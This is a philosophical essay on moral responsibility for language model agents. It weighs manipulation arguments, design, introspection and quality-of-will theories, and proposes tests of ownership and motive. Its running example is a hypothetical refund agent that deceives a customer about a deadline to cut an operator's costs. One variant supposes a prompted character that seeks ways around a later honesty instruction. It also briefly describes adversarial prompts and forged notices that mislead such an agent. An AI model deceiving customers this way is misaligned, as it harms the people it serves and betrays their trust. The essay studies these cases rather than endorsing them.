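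Research on introspection bears on whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) added the activity pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

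A second experiment by Lindsey bears more directly on ownership. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its claim to own the word therefore depended partly on its internal states, as the evidence condition would require, but an experimenter could fake that evidence by injecting the concept.

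Other results are mixed. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models trained to choose risky gambles, without being given any description of that pattern, described themselves as inclined to take risks. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with altered stored results also suggests that some self-descriptions have internal causes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models and found no sign that a model's answers about language predicted its own internal probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. None of these studies tested whether a model believes that others may fairly blame it. They make it plausible that a model can have some evidence about its own states, but its self-reports are too unreliable for an observer to accept "I take responsibility" at face value.

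### Pereboom's Plum and Mele's Ernie

Manipulation arguments began as a challenge to compatibilism about people. Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain as an adult so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason in a way that is often selfish.
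3. Strict training at home and in his community had the same effect.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is relevant to responsibility, so readers should excuse Plum in the fourth case too. For example, it should not matter whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the murder.

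Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion with one case. Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and complete state of her deterministic world to assemble a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will decide to bring the event about. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes the argument, which has two premises. The first is that, because of how his zygote came about, Ernie is not responsible. The second is that an ordinary zygote in a deterministic world does not differ significantly from his. The conclusion is that determinism rules out responsibility.

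Kearns replies by asking what excuses Ernie. To answer that earlier causes determined his actions is to assume the argument's conclusion. If he is excused because Diana designed him to act that way, ordinary people differ from him in the respect that matters, because nobody designed them. This is a good defence of compatibilism about people, but it does not extend to language model agents, which have designers. Someone who thinks that Diana's planning excuses Ernie has to explain why a developer's planning would not excuse the refund agent.

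One possible explanation is that developers are much less like Diana than they first appear. Diana knows and intends everything Ernie will do, whereas a developer cannot foresee most of what its model will write. The developer in the refund case may never have thought about refund deadlines.

### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered attitudes

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) argues that robots could not be responsible even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), gives the argument in detail. It supposes that robots have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, then argues that the origin of these capacities still matters.

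Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth prefers a more varied life, for good reasons, until her dean hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and, on reflection, fully approves of her new values. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now the same in the relevant respects.

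Hakli and Mäkelä adopt Mele's idea that an attitude is compelled if an agent did not arrange to have it and cannot get rid of it. They argue that every robot needs some built-in attitude, such as a reward function to maximise, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn. Since the robot cannot get rid of that attitude, the attitude is compelled, and the robot is not responsible for actions that stem from it. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, comes to hate the killing, and gives up nearly all his values to campaign for peace.

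The argument does not fit language models well. A reward function scores a model's outputs during training and is normally absent when the model handles refunds. Training may leave the model wanting something like high scores or wanting to help customers, and only evidence about the particular model can show which.

The inference from compelled attitudes to a lack of responsibility is also doubtful. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) points out that an agent compelled to have an attitude need not be compelled to act on it. In one of Mele's later examples, Carl has vowed to give up snacks, and a manipulator gives him a resistible urge to eat one about once a day. Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time, and he seems as responsible for giving in as he would be if the urges had arisen naturally. The refund agent might likewise be able to resist a built-in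 wish to please the retailer.

People also have desires they did not choose and cannot remove, such as a taste for sugar. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of causation matters, not causation as such. But they also say that a compelled attitude need not come from an agent, which makes it hard to see why evolution does not compel human beings in the same way.

### What each reply requires of a designer

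In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory, though some theories constrain the designer more than others. The theories differ mainly in how they treat agents like Beth, Plum and Ernie.

Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson give what philosophers call a hard-line reply, which accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. Frankfurt holds that someone who acts wholeheartedly on a desire that fits the rest of her mind is responsible, however she got the desire. On this view, a designer could make a responsible agent by any method that gives it the right structure. Anyone who holds the view must also accept that Beth is responsible for acting on the values the brainwashers gave her.

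Fischer's historical theory excuses Plum in the first case but not in the second. Gudmunsen (2023) reports in *Artificial Moral Agency* that Fischer thinks neuroscientists who program Plum from the start can still leave him with mechanisms that are his own. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (2021) also defends a positive historical condition, which requires a responsible agent to have a certain kind of past. On this theory, a designer can create an agent's way of reasoning but cannot install the agent's ownership of it in advance. The agent needs a period in which it acts, receives responses, and comes to see itself as responsible because of them.

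Bypassing views hold that manipulation excuses an agent when it changes her values without engaging her capacity to assess and revise them. De Marco stresses that bypassing is not enough, since advertising and moods do it to everyone. It must also be drastic and leave the agent with no earlier values that could help her act differently. This allows a designer to shape a system before it can assess values, but restricts later changes.

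Manipulator-focused views are the most demanding, because they locate the problem in another agent's influence. Robyn Repko Waller's version requires the manipulator to intend the action. It would not excuse the refund agent, because neither the retailer nor the developer intended it to lie. Gudmunsen drops this requirement in the 2023 thesis, arguing that people can manipulate others by accident. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not responsible for an action if the action's causal source is something another agent did. The causal source is roughly the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. A designer would then have to avoid being the main cause of what the agent does, and Gudmunsen recommends letting artificial agents evolve instead.

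In the refund case, one could test whether the lie's causal source is the model or the retailer's prompt by varying each. If the agent lies under almost any instruction to save money, but a different model with the same prompt does not, the lie depends more on the model than on the retailer's wording. The retailer would then not be the source of the lie, but the developer still could be, since its training may explain why the two models behave differently.

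### Why companies might be different

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, tries to explain why people who blame companies should not also blame machines, though both are designed. Courtenage compares design to covert manipulation, in which one person secretly plants the beliefs and desires that another acts on. A design fixes a machine's desires and how it chooses, so the machine always has an excuse. A company's founders also give it goals and procedures, but its decisions depend on human members whose wills the design does not control. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers. Courtenage concludes that manipulation excuses only when it is total, and that a company's design is never total.

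Courtenage argues that letting a machine rewrite its own code does not make it responsible, because its original design determines how it judges the changes. But he allows that a design might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the people it meets.

Courtenage says that a design must control a machine because its creators need assurance that it will achieve their goal. Developers of language models do not have that assurance, and most of what a model learns in pretraining comes from text written by many other people with conflicting values. If only total manipulation excuses an agent, language models may already be closer to Courtenage's weak design than to a facial recognition program. However, the people who wrote the training text do not take part in the agent's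 decisions, whereas board members do take part in a company's, so Courtenage's reason for sparing companies does not directly apply to language models.

### Agents without a past

If responsible agents must have the right kind of past, nobody can be responsible for her first action. Mele doubts this because of what David Zimmerman called "instant agents", which come into existence with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values. One example is Mele's Athena, who appears by magic and can drop any of her values at will. His "minutelings" are cloned bodies that stay unconscious for years, then receive a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including false memories, and live for at most a minute afterwards. Mele does not know whether a minuteling that faces a serious moral decision in that minute is responsible.

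An instance of the refund agent resembles Athena in some ways. It begins a conversation with a full set of dispositions, handles one request and stops. Unlike Athena, it has a long causal history in training. But if the agent is the instance and not the trained character, it may have no history of its own as an agent.

Mele therefore prefers a negative condition, which only rules out certain histories for a responsible agent. A person is not responsible for an action if he was responsible for long-standing values that ruled out even wanting to do it, and recent manipulation without his consent reversed those values so thoroughly that nothing left of them could help him do otherwise. A newly trained model was never responsible for any earlier values, so Mele's condition does not excuse it, but this does not show that the model is responsible.

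Mele also discusses Mickey, a kind boy who is just reaching the age of responsibility when manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal. The next day he gleefully does something unkind. He was not yet responsible for his old values, so the negative condition does not cover him. Mele still thinks it unfair to blame him, because he had learned from the effects of his behaviour and would probably not have been unkind without the manipulators. The same reasoning would favour excusing an honest refund agent that someone retrained to lie.

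### The frozen reward signal

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects instead to the kind of process that training produces. Current methods train a model toward a fixed target, such as a reward model built from people's preferences. Spizzirri argues that this makes the model sensitive to the target rather than to the moral considerations the target was meant to represent. The two kinds produce the same behaviour in familiar situations but different behaviour in new ones. A system that is responsive only through this kind of optimisation has only the outward form of guidance control.

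Spizzirri argues that more frequent retraining would not help, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. Learning within a conversation doesn't help either, because it leaves the weights unchanged and is lost when the conversation ends. To be truly responsive, an agent would need a continuing connection to people's moral practice that let it revise even its concepts of honesty or harm.

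Spizzirri compares a lookup table that outputs "2" for "1+1" with a calculator that adds. The comparison undermines the argument, because the calculator's circuits are as fixed as the table. The two differ in how they arrive at their answers, and a fixed training target could in principle produce a mechanism that arrives at moral judgments in the right way. Fischer and Ravizza also hold the mechanism fixed when they ask how it would respond to different reasons. Someone whose values have not changed for forty years can still be responsible for acting on them.

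The argument is stronger against ownership than against responsiveness, because an agent that keeps nothing it learns from its mistakes has little chance to build up the evidence that taking responsibility requires. Spizzirri admits having no test to distinguish real responsiveness from a good simulation in a given system. Still, the prediction about new situations supports using unfamiliar hardships in the refund protocol.

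### Which changes bypass the agent?

Whether a change gives an agent reasons or bypasses its reasoning depends partly on whether the agent could have considered and rejected the change. Its ability to do so varies with the method people use to shape a language model agent.

| Change | What it alters | Can the agent weigh it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weights that start out random | There is no agent yet |
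| Post-training | Weights of a model that can already represent reasons | In part |
| System prompt | Context | Usually |
| Later fine-tune | Weights of a model with a settled character | No |
| Adversarial prompt | Context | Only if it works through its meaning |

Pretraining cannot bypass capacities that do not exist yet. It is closer to the genes and early surroundings that give a child her abilities, and a compatibilist who accepts these influences on people has little reason to object to pretraining.

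Post-training is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, the model's own reasoning produces the answers that the algorithm then strengthens or weakens. In Constitutional AI, a method that Spizzirri discusses, the model also criticises and revises its answers against written principles. In both cases the model's capacities help to shape what it becomes. But the algorithm changes the weights whether or not the model would approve, so post-training is only partly like persuading someone.

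An instruction in the system prompt such as "keep refund costs down" gives the agent a consideration it can weigh against others, much as a manager's instruction does for an employee. Later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is much more like what happened to Beth. If the retailer retrained an honest agent on thousands of conversations containing false deadlines, it would change the agent's dispositions without giving the agent anything to consider.

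Adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model misbehave, come in two kinds. The first is a lie or a bad argument, such as a forged notice that the law has shortened all refund periods. It works through the agent's reasoning, and if it excuses the agent, it does so because the agent was reasonably mistaken. The second is a string of apparently meaningless characters that an automated search has found to change the output. Rewording the prompt can distinguish the two. A lie or argument should still work in other words, while a prompt that works only in its exact form is probably bypassing the agent's reasoning.

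### The refund agent's excuse

In the original refund case, the retailer's only known influence is an instruction that left the agent free to tell the truth. The instruction gave the agent a reason to save money and did not bypass the agent. On a bypassing view, the instruction doesn't excuse the lie, any more than a sales target excuses a salesman who lies to meet it. Any excuse has to come from earlier training. If post-training made the agent generally eager to meet its operator's goals, but also gave it a concern for honesty that it could have acted on, the agent resembles Carl with his urge to snack.

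The verdict would change if the retailer had retrained the agent on false deadlines and none of its earlier honesty remained. The agent would have much the same excuse as Mickey, and whoever ordered the retraining would be morally responsible, whatever the law says about who must pay. An attributionist might reply that the lie expresses indifference to the customer, wherever that indifference came from.

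Even without manipulation, Fischer and Ravizza would require the agent to have taken responsibility for its way of handling refunds. Nothing in the refund case shows that it has. An agent with a trained habit of apologising and no memory of earlier customers would probably fail the evidence condition.

### Testing for ownership

A test for ownership has to separate an agent that recognises its own actions from one that apologises for anything. The tester can take two groups of conversations in which the customer received a false deadline. In one group the agent wrote the false date itself. In the other it was about to give the true date, as it almost always does in that set-up, but a filter replaced it. The tester then asks the agent whether the false date was its own doing, without mentioning the filter. If *o* is the share of its own lies that it accepts and *f* is the share of the filter's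 lies that it accepts, then

ownership score = *o* − *f*

If the agent accepts 90 of 100 of its own lies and 84 of 100 of the filter's, the score is 6 percentage points, and its apologies are little evidence of ownership. The score would be 70 points if it accepted only 20 of the filter's. The agent cannot remember writing a text, because the text produces the same stored results whoever put it into the context. It can only judge whether the words fit the states that led up to them, as the model did in Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word. It may also notice that a message is out of character, so the tester should match the two groups of lies for style and plausibility.

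The tester should then challenge the agent's answer. In some runs, the tester insists without evidence that a program cannot be to blame or that the agent must have lied. In others, the tester shows the agent a log recording whether the filter changed the message. An agent that bases its view of itself on evidence should change its answer if the log contradicts it, but not because the tester insists. The tester should repeat this in new wordings and over long conversations, since an agent that takes responsibility at the first question and denies it at the tenth does not have a stable view of itself.

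Owning an error should also affect what the agent does. The tester can give it a tool for reopening claims, leave the instruction about costs in place, and have the customer complain. The agent should check the order record, admit that its message was false, and reopen the claim even though this costs the retailer 400 euros. As a control, some customers should complain when the deadline really had passed, to test whether the agent is correcting errors or giving in to every complaint. The tester can then send a similar request from another customer and see whether the agent checks the date more carefully. With fixed weights, any improvement can last only while the record of the error stays in the agent's context or memory. The tester should therefore repeat the request after clearing the context but keeping the agent's usual memory.

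## Quality of will

A customer who lost 400 euros because an agent sent her a false message may want to know why it did so, even if the answer will not get her money back. She has little to resent if the agent misread a date, but much more if it knew the right date and did not care about her loss. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) builds an account of responsibility on reactions like these. Someone who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt or malice, but you will resent the second person in a way you will not resent the first.

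Strawson held that people demand some goodwill or regard from each other, and that the reactive attitudes are responses to whether they get it. Some pleas, such as "he didn't realise" or "he was pushed", excuse a person. They suggest that he caused the injury without lacking regard, and they leave him open to resentment for other things he does. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", exempt him, because they suggest that resentment is the wrong response to him in general. A refund agent that misread the date would have an excuse. Someone who says the agent is only a program is asking for an exemption.

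An agent's quality of will is the good will, ill will or indifference that its action expresses. Many theories based on this idea set no condition on the agent's history. A language model agent could therefore be responsible on such a theory even if it has never taken responsibility for its way of deliberating.

### Desires, judgments and cares

Philosophers disagree about which mental states make up an agent's will. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) identifies them as intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. An agent has good will if she intrinsically desires what is right or good, and is indifferent if she lacks such desires. She must also think of what she wants in the right way. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes that Jim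 is another person's property. Arpaly and Schroeder give Huck credit if he acts on an intrinsic desire that everybody be treated with respect. His mistaken belief about property doesn't count against him because it doesn't motivate him.

Attributionists such as Scanlon, Smith and Talbert base quality of will on evaluative judgments instead. Smith defends this view in her reply to Shoemaker, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, on the grounds that others can intelligibly ask a person to justify whatever reflects her judgments about reasons, but not her height. The judgments need not be conscious. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may still treat a person's race as a reason not to hire him, and she has to answer for that.

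Shoemaker and Chandra Sripada base it on what the agent cares about. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024), Shoemaker identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, while Sripada identifies it with a more complex state closely tied to the agent's normative judgments. Shoemaker's example is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thinks her care reveals who she is without resting on any judgment. Smith replies that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would probably not feel this way, so the care does rest on reasons that come from a shared history. Smith admits that there may be no rational way to settle the disagreement.

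The choice between these views affects whether a machine can count as caring about anything. If caring requires emotions, an agent without emotions cares about nothing, however badly it treats people. An agent that weighs considerations in writing is a more natural candidate for making evaluative judgments than for having emotions. Desires may require the least, and Altehenger and colleagues rely on them to avoid assuming that AI systems have emotions or make normative judgments.

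### Travis and Tesber

Their argument starts by comparing a taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis cares only about profit. He obeys traffic rules when that is profitable and breaks them when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there to see, so he runs the man over. Tesber has the same goal and has learned the same things about traffic rules. It detects the man and the inattentive passengers, makes the same inference, and runs the man over.

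Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is blameworthy too:

1. If an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good, rationally explains what an agent does, the agent is blameworthy for it.
2. AI systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
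4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy for running him over.

"Blameworthy" here has only the attributability sense. It means it is fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, but does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment.

The principle about blameworthiness comes from Arpaly and Schroeder, and Altehenger and colleagues mostly assume it. Desires rationally explain an action, roughly, when the action is the one that best satisfies them. If *w*ᵢ is the strength of the agent's intrinsic desire *i*, and *P*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that action *a* satisfies it, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

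*V*(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*a*)

Travis and Tesber weigh only profit. The desires they lack need not be for morality as a whole, because Arpaly and Schroeder also count desires for part of what is right, such as desires to tell the truth, relieve suffering or avoid killing.

Altehenger and colleagues support the premise that AI systems can have intrinsic desires by going through four theories of desire. On the standard functionalist theory, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, and the desire is intrinsic if it does not depend on a more basic one. Tesber has this disposition toward profit. A critic might object that Tesber has no beliefs because beliefs must help to produce speech, but that requirement would also deny beliefs to infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia. Language model agents avoid the objection because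 they produce language.

Teleofunctionalists hold that a desire is a state whose proper function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution or learning gives the state its function in animals, and a designer's intentions can give it one in a machine.

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold the reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal that strengthens the connection between her step and his, then on this theory Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him. By "reward" Schroeder mainly means a cause of reinforcement, not necessarily pleasure, according to a review of his earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Altehenger and colleagues suppose that Tesber learns in the same way from representations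 of profit, in which case it desires profit on this theory too.

Finally, the phenomenological theory identifies desires with dispositions to have feelings such as pleasure. Altehenger and colleagues answer only that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so the theory does not rule out desires in machines.

The premise that Tesber lacks a desire to avoid killing is true by stipulation, but the same premise about a real system would need evidence.

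### Explaining an action by what is missing

It is harder to show that a missing desire explains what Tesber did. Tesber would have stopped if it had wanted strongly enough to avoid killing people, but that is not enough to show that the missing desire explains its action. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that a failed harvest would have succeeded if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, yet nobody would explain the failure by the aliens' absence. One might explain it by a lack of rain, because rain could easily have come. A missing desire therefore explains an action only if the agent has the desire and acts differently in nearby possible worlds, meaning possible situations much like the actual one. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber meets this condition, because its programmers could easily have given it the desire, or it could have learned the desire in a different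 environment.

This also lets Altehenger and colleagues respond to the objection that their argument implies too much blameworthiness. Dogs and toddlers have intrinsic desires and may lack the desire to avoid killing people, but few would call them blameworthy. The response is that biology keeps dogs and toddlers from having such a sophisticated desire in any nearby world, so its absence does not explain their behavior.

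The reply wrongly makes blame depend on how easily someone could have changed Tesber, which is largely a fact about its programmers and their tools. If geneticists found an easy way to breed dogs that wanted to avoid killing, ordinary dogs would not become ruthless as a result. The reply also seems to make a robotic vacuum cleaner blameworthy for crushing a hamster if it has even a simple desire for clean floors and its maker could easily have added a hamster detector and a goal of keeping hamsters alive.

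A better condition would require the agent to represent the feature that makes its action wrong. Tesber registered a man in the road and calculated that running him over was efficient, while the vacuum cleaner registered only an obstacle. Altehenger and colleagues add that they could accept some animals being blameworthy, since they mean this only in the attributability sense. That makes blameworthy dogs easier to accept, but does little to make blameworthy vacuum cleaners plausible.

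### Counterintuitive conclusions and manipulated agents

Some readers will reject the theory because they find it absurd to blame a taxi. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this would still be an interesting result, because either an important account of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire would have to be false. They also stress that their conclusion is modest, since it does not show that Tesber should suffer anything or owes anyone an explanation. If the responsibility gap is the lack of someone to punish, then showing that the taxi is blameworthy does not fill it.

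They answer Hakli and Mäkelä's objection about engineered attitudes by separating two senses of responsibility. If the objection is that blaming engineered agents in ways that harm them would be unfair, it is compatible with the view that Tesber is ruthless. If it is that Tesber cannot be ruthless at all, it is implausible. Had neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to sanction him, but he would be no less ruthless. This seems right about traits. If a retailer retrained an honest refund agent to lie, the agent would become dishonest.

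### Regard in a decision threshold

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, look for something like quality of will in much simpler systems. They hold that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, and that the difference shows in the thresholds it applies to each group.

A refund example shows how concern can set a threshold. Suppose an algorithm estimates the probability *p* that a claim is genuine. Let *a* be the weight it gives to refusing a genuine claim, and *b* the weight it gives to paying a false one. It does best by paying when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means when

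*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the algorithm pays any claim that is more than 20 per cent likely to be genuine. If *a* is only 1 for customers from another district, it pays their claims only above 50 per cent. The algorithm therefore refuses a claim from the second district that is 40 per cent likely to be genuine, though it would pay the same claim from the first, because it gives less weight to wronging people in the second. If the thresholds were equal, one district might still have more refusals because more of its claims were false, but this would not show less concern for the people there.

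Altehenger and colleagues identify three differences between their work and that of Babic and Johnson King. Babic and Johnson King study decision-making algorithms, not full AI systems. They think that resentment and indignation, not just disapproval, can be fitting responses to an algorithm. They also think that Arpaly and Schroeder's account does not apply to such algorithms, which have no normative judgments in the usual sense but can tend to treat some things as evaluatively significant.

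An advantage of this approach is that it makes regard measurable and a matter of degree. But a threshold may reflect the regard of someone other than the agent. If a manager set the threshold at 50 per cent for one district, customers there should resent the manager. Comparing groups also cannot detect an agent that treats everyone equally badly. If a refund agent deceives all customers alike, one has to compare the weight it gives to customers with the weight it gives to the retailer's money.

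### Desires in a model with frozen weights

Altehenger and colleagues do not discuss language models, but the reward theory, taken literally, implies that the deployed refund agent has no intrinsic desires. On that theory, having a desire means having a system that releases learning signals in response to what one represents. Nothing that happens in a conversation changes the deployed agent's weights. Even during training, a separate program usually computes the reward, whereas Louis's reward system is part of Louis. If the agent has no intrinsic desires, no desire could rationally explain its lie, and the agent would not be blameworthy under Arpaly and Schroeder's principle.

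A defender of machine blameworthiness might compare the agent to a woman who still loves her children while a drug stops her from learning for an afternoon. However, she still has the learning system that the drug is blocking, and a deployed model may have no such system. An agent with a memory can note that a certain reply closed a complaint and use that reply again, but this looks more like drawing a conclusion from a record than like reinforcement.

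The reward theory also has a strange consequence. Suppose a developer runs two identical copies of the refund agent but keeps training only one, using a reward system that counts as part of that copy. Both copies read the same context and send the same lie. On the reward theory, only the copy still in training could be indifferent to its customer, even though identical computations produced both lies. It is hard to believe that a customer's resentment should depend on whether the weights are updated afterwards.

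Learning and motivation are difficult to separate in people. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds that this may show only that desires need the dopamine system to produce action, and that some desires, based on judgments about what is best, may come from elsewhere. A language model with frozen weights that pursues a goal through many steps seems to have motivation without reinforcement. This is some reason to think that the reward theory describes how desires work in animals, not what every desire is.

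The functionalist theory is compatible with frozen weights because they keep an agent's dispositions stable. The teleofunctionalist theory is too, because a state that training shaped to produce certain behaviour keeps that function after training ends, as a tool does after it is made. But a single lie is not enough for a desire on either theory. In the functionalist's sense, the refund agent wants low costs only if it would use other suitable means when it could not lie, so a habit of writing "Unfortunately" would not count as that desire.

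### The will of a character in a prompt

Suppose the retailer's prompt had told the agent to play Max, a clerk who enjoys cheating customers, and Max had lied about a deadline. It seems natural to call Max malicious, but he is a fictional character, and it is less clear that anything real is malicious.

On the functionalist theory, an intrinsic desire cannot depend on a more basic desire. If the agent cheats customers only because it wants to play whatever part its operator assigns, Max's desire to cheat is not intrinsic. The agent resembles an actor who plays Iago without being malicious himself. But an actor who followed a script by stealing a real spectator's money would show a lack of concern for the spectator. Similarly, the agent's willingness to play Max when a customer stands to lose 400 euros expresses indifference to the customer, even if Max's malice is only a performance. The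 agent would have an excuse if it reasonably believed that the customer was fictional too.

A prompt might also work more like hypnosis than a script, and create a disposition to cheat that does not depend on any wish to follow instructions. To test this, the retailer could tell the agent halfway through the conversation to be honest from then on. An agent that was playing a part would stop cheating, while one that had come to want to cheat customers for its own sake would look for ways around the new instruction. In the second case, the character would have a will of its own while the prompt lasted. Strawson groups post-hypnotic suggestion with the plea "He wasn't himself", and observes that people resent someone less for what he did when he was not himself. Disapproval of Max would then have little bearing on the trained character that normally handles refunds.

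### Knowing that it is wrong

Nothing in Tesber's description suggests that it has moral concepts. It is indifferent to killing much as a calculator is indifferent to poetry. Travis presumably knows that people think killing is wrong but is not moved by this. Language models are closer to Travis in this respect. The refund agent can probably explain why deceiving customers wrongs them, so if it lies anyway, "indifferent" describes it more naturally than it describes Tesber.

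Arpaly and Schroeder's principle does not require this knowledge. Altehenger and colleagues note that other prominent theorists agree with Shoemaker that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But moral concepts strengthen the case for blaming language model agents. An agent that represents a message as deceiving someone meets the extra condition that the vacuum cleaner failed. Developers also often train models to be honest, so the refund agent could realistically have had a stronger desire for honesty, and the lack of that stronger desire can explain the lie. Moral concepts also make Smith's version of the theory easier to apply. If an agent writes that the customer will lose 400 euros and concludes that saving costs matters more, it has at least produced something that looks like an evaluative judgment.

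An agent with moral concepts can also care a little about telling the truth and still lie. It will do so if its desire to tell the truth has a strength of 1, its desire to save money has a strength of 3, and each option is certain to satisfy one of these desires. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an agent is blameworthy to the extent that its action manifests bad desires or a lack of good ones. This agent would therefore be less blameworthy than one with no desire to tell the truth. The amount of blame may also depend on the circumstances. *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises an earlier book by Arpaly in which blame varies with how hard it was for the agent to do the right thing.

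### Three motives for the false message

Suppose first that the refund agent lied out of indifference. It knew that the deadline had not passed, wanted to keep costs down, and had no intrinsic desire to be truthful or to spare customers a loss. If a version with such a desire would have given the right date, the missing desire explains the lie, and the agent is blameworthy on any theory of desire that allows it to have desires. On Smith's view, it is blameworthy if treating the customer's loss as unimportant counts as a judgment. On Shoemaker's view, an agent incapable of emotion would not care about the retailer's money either, so its lie could not express what it cares about.

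The agent may have lied out of loyalty, because it wanted the retailer to do well for the retailer's own sake. A variant of Huck's case suggests that this loyalty does not excuse the lie. If Huck protected Jim only because he wanted never to turn in a friend, he would deserve no praise, since he would also have protected a friend who was planning something dreadful. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that putting friendship above everything else would show moral indifference. An agent that puts the retailer above everything else likewise shows indifference to the customer, and is blameworthy for that. Its loyalty may still include something good, such as a desire to keep commitments, whereas an agent that enjoyed deceiving people would show ill will. On Smith's view, the loyal agent must answer for judging that the retailer's interest outweighed the customer's claim to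 the truth.

Finally, the agent may have made an honest mistake. The order record was in its context, but perhaps it misread 5 June as 6 May and believed that the deadline had passed. A stronger desire to be truthful would not have changed the message, because the agent was already trying to tell the truth. The false message was therefore not a lie and expressed no lack of good will. Kubala (2025), in *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility*, similarly argues that whether a pianist plays all the right notes of a Chopin étude does not in itself reveal her attitudes, though she may show laziness in how she plays.

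Carelessness can therefore defeat the excuse. Suppose the agent noticed that the date was ambiguous and could have checked it with one more tool call, but didn't because a mistake would hurt only the customer. If it had cared more about her, it would have checked, so its lack of concern helps explain the error. Smith likewise holds people responsible for many things they fail to notice, because what people notice often reflects what they think is important.

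Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that even anger and resentment can be justified when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's will. If that is right, an honest mistake doesn't always rule out blame, and the customer might be justified in resenting an agent that had tried to give her the correct date.

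## Testing what a language model agent cares about

A tester may find that the refund agent becomes honest when a customer mentions her rent. This shows that the agent can respond to a moral reason, but not why it lied to a customer who didn't mention rent. It may have wanted that customer to lose the money, accepted her loss in order to keep costs down, or failed to notice that she would lose anything. Theories based on quality of will judge these three cases differently. A test of reasons-responsiveness adds reasons against the lie but leaves the agent's motive in place, so testing quality of will requires changing the motive, by varying what the lie achieves, what is lost by being honest, and what other ways there are to get the same result.

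### What the agent intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that a tester can apply without asking the agent anything. An agent intends an outcome *o* with an action *a* if another action *a*′ would become just as good for the agent once *o* was guaranteed to follow from *a*′ too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

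The refund agent lied to the customer because its desires to save money and to tell the truth have strengths of 3 and 1. If the manufacturer were going to repay the retailer for this refund, telling the truth would satisfy both desires and be worth 4. The agent would then tell the truth, so it intended to save the money by lying. If instead the refund were going to get lost, so that the retailer paid but the customer received nothing, telling the truth would still be worth only 1. The agent would still lie, so it did not intend her loss. It did intend to deceive her, because her false belief was its means of saving the money.

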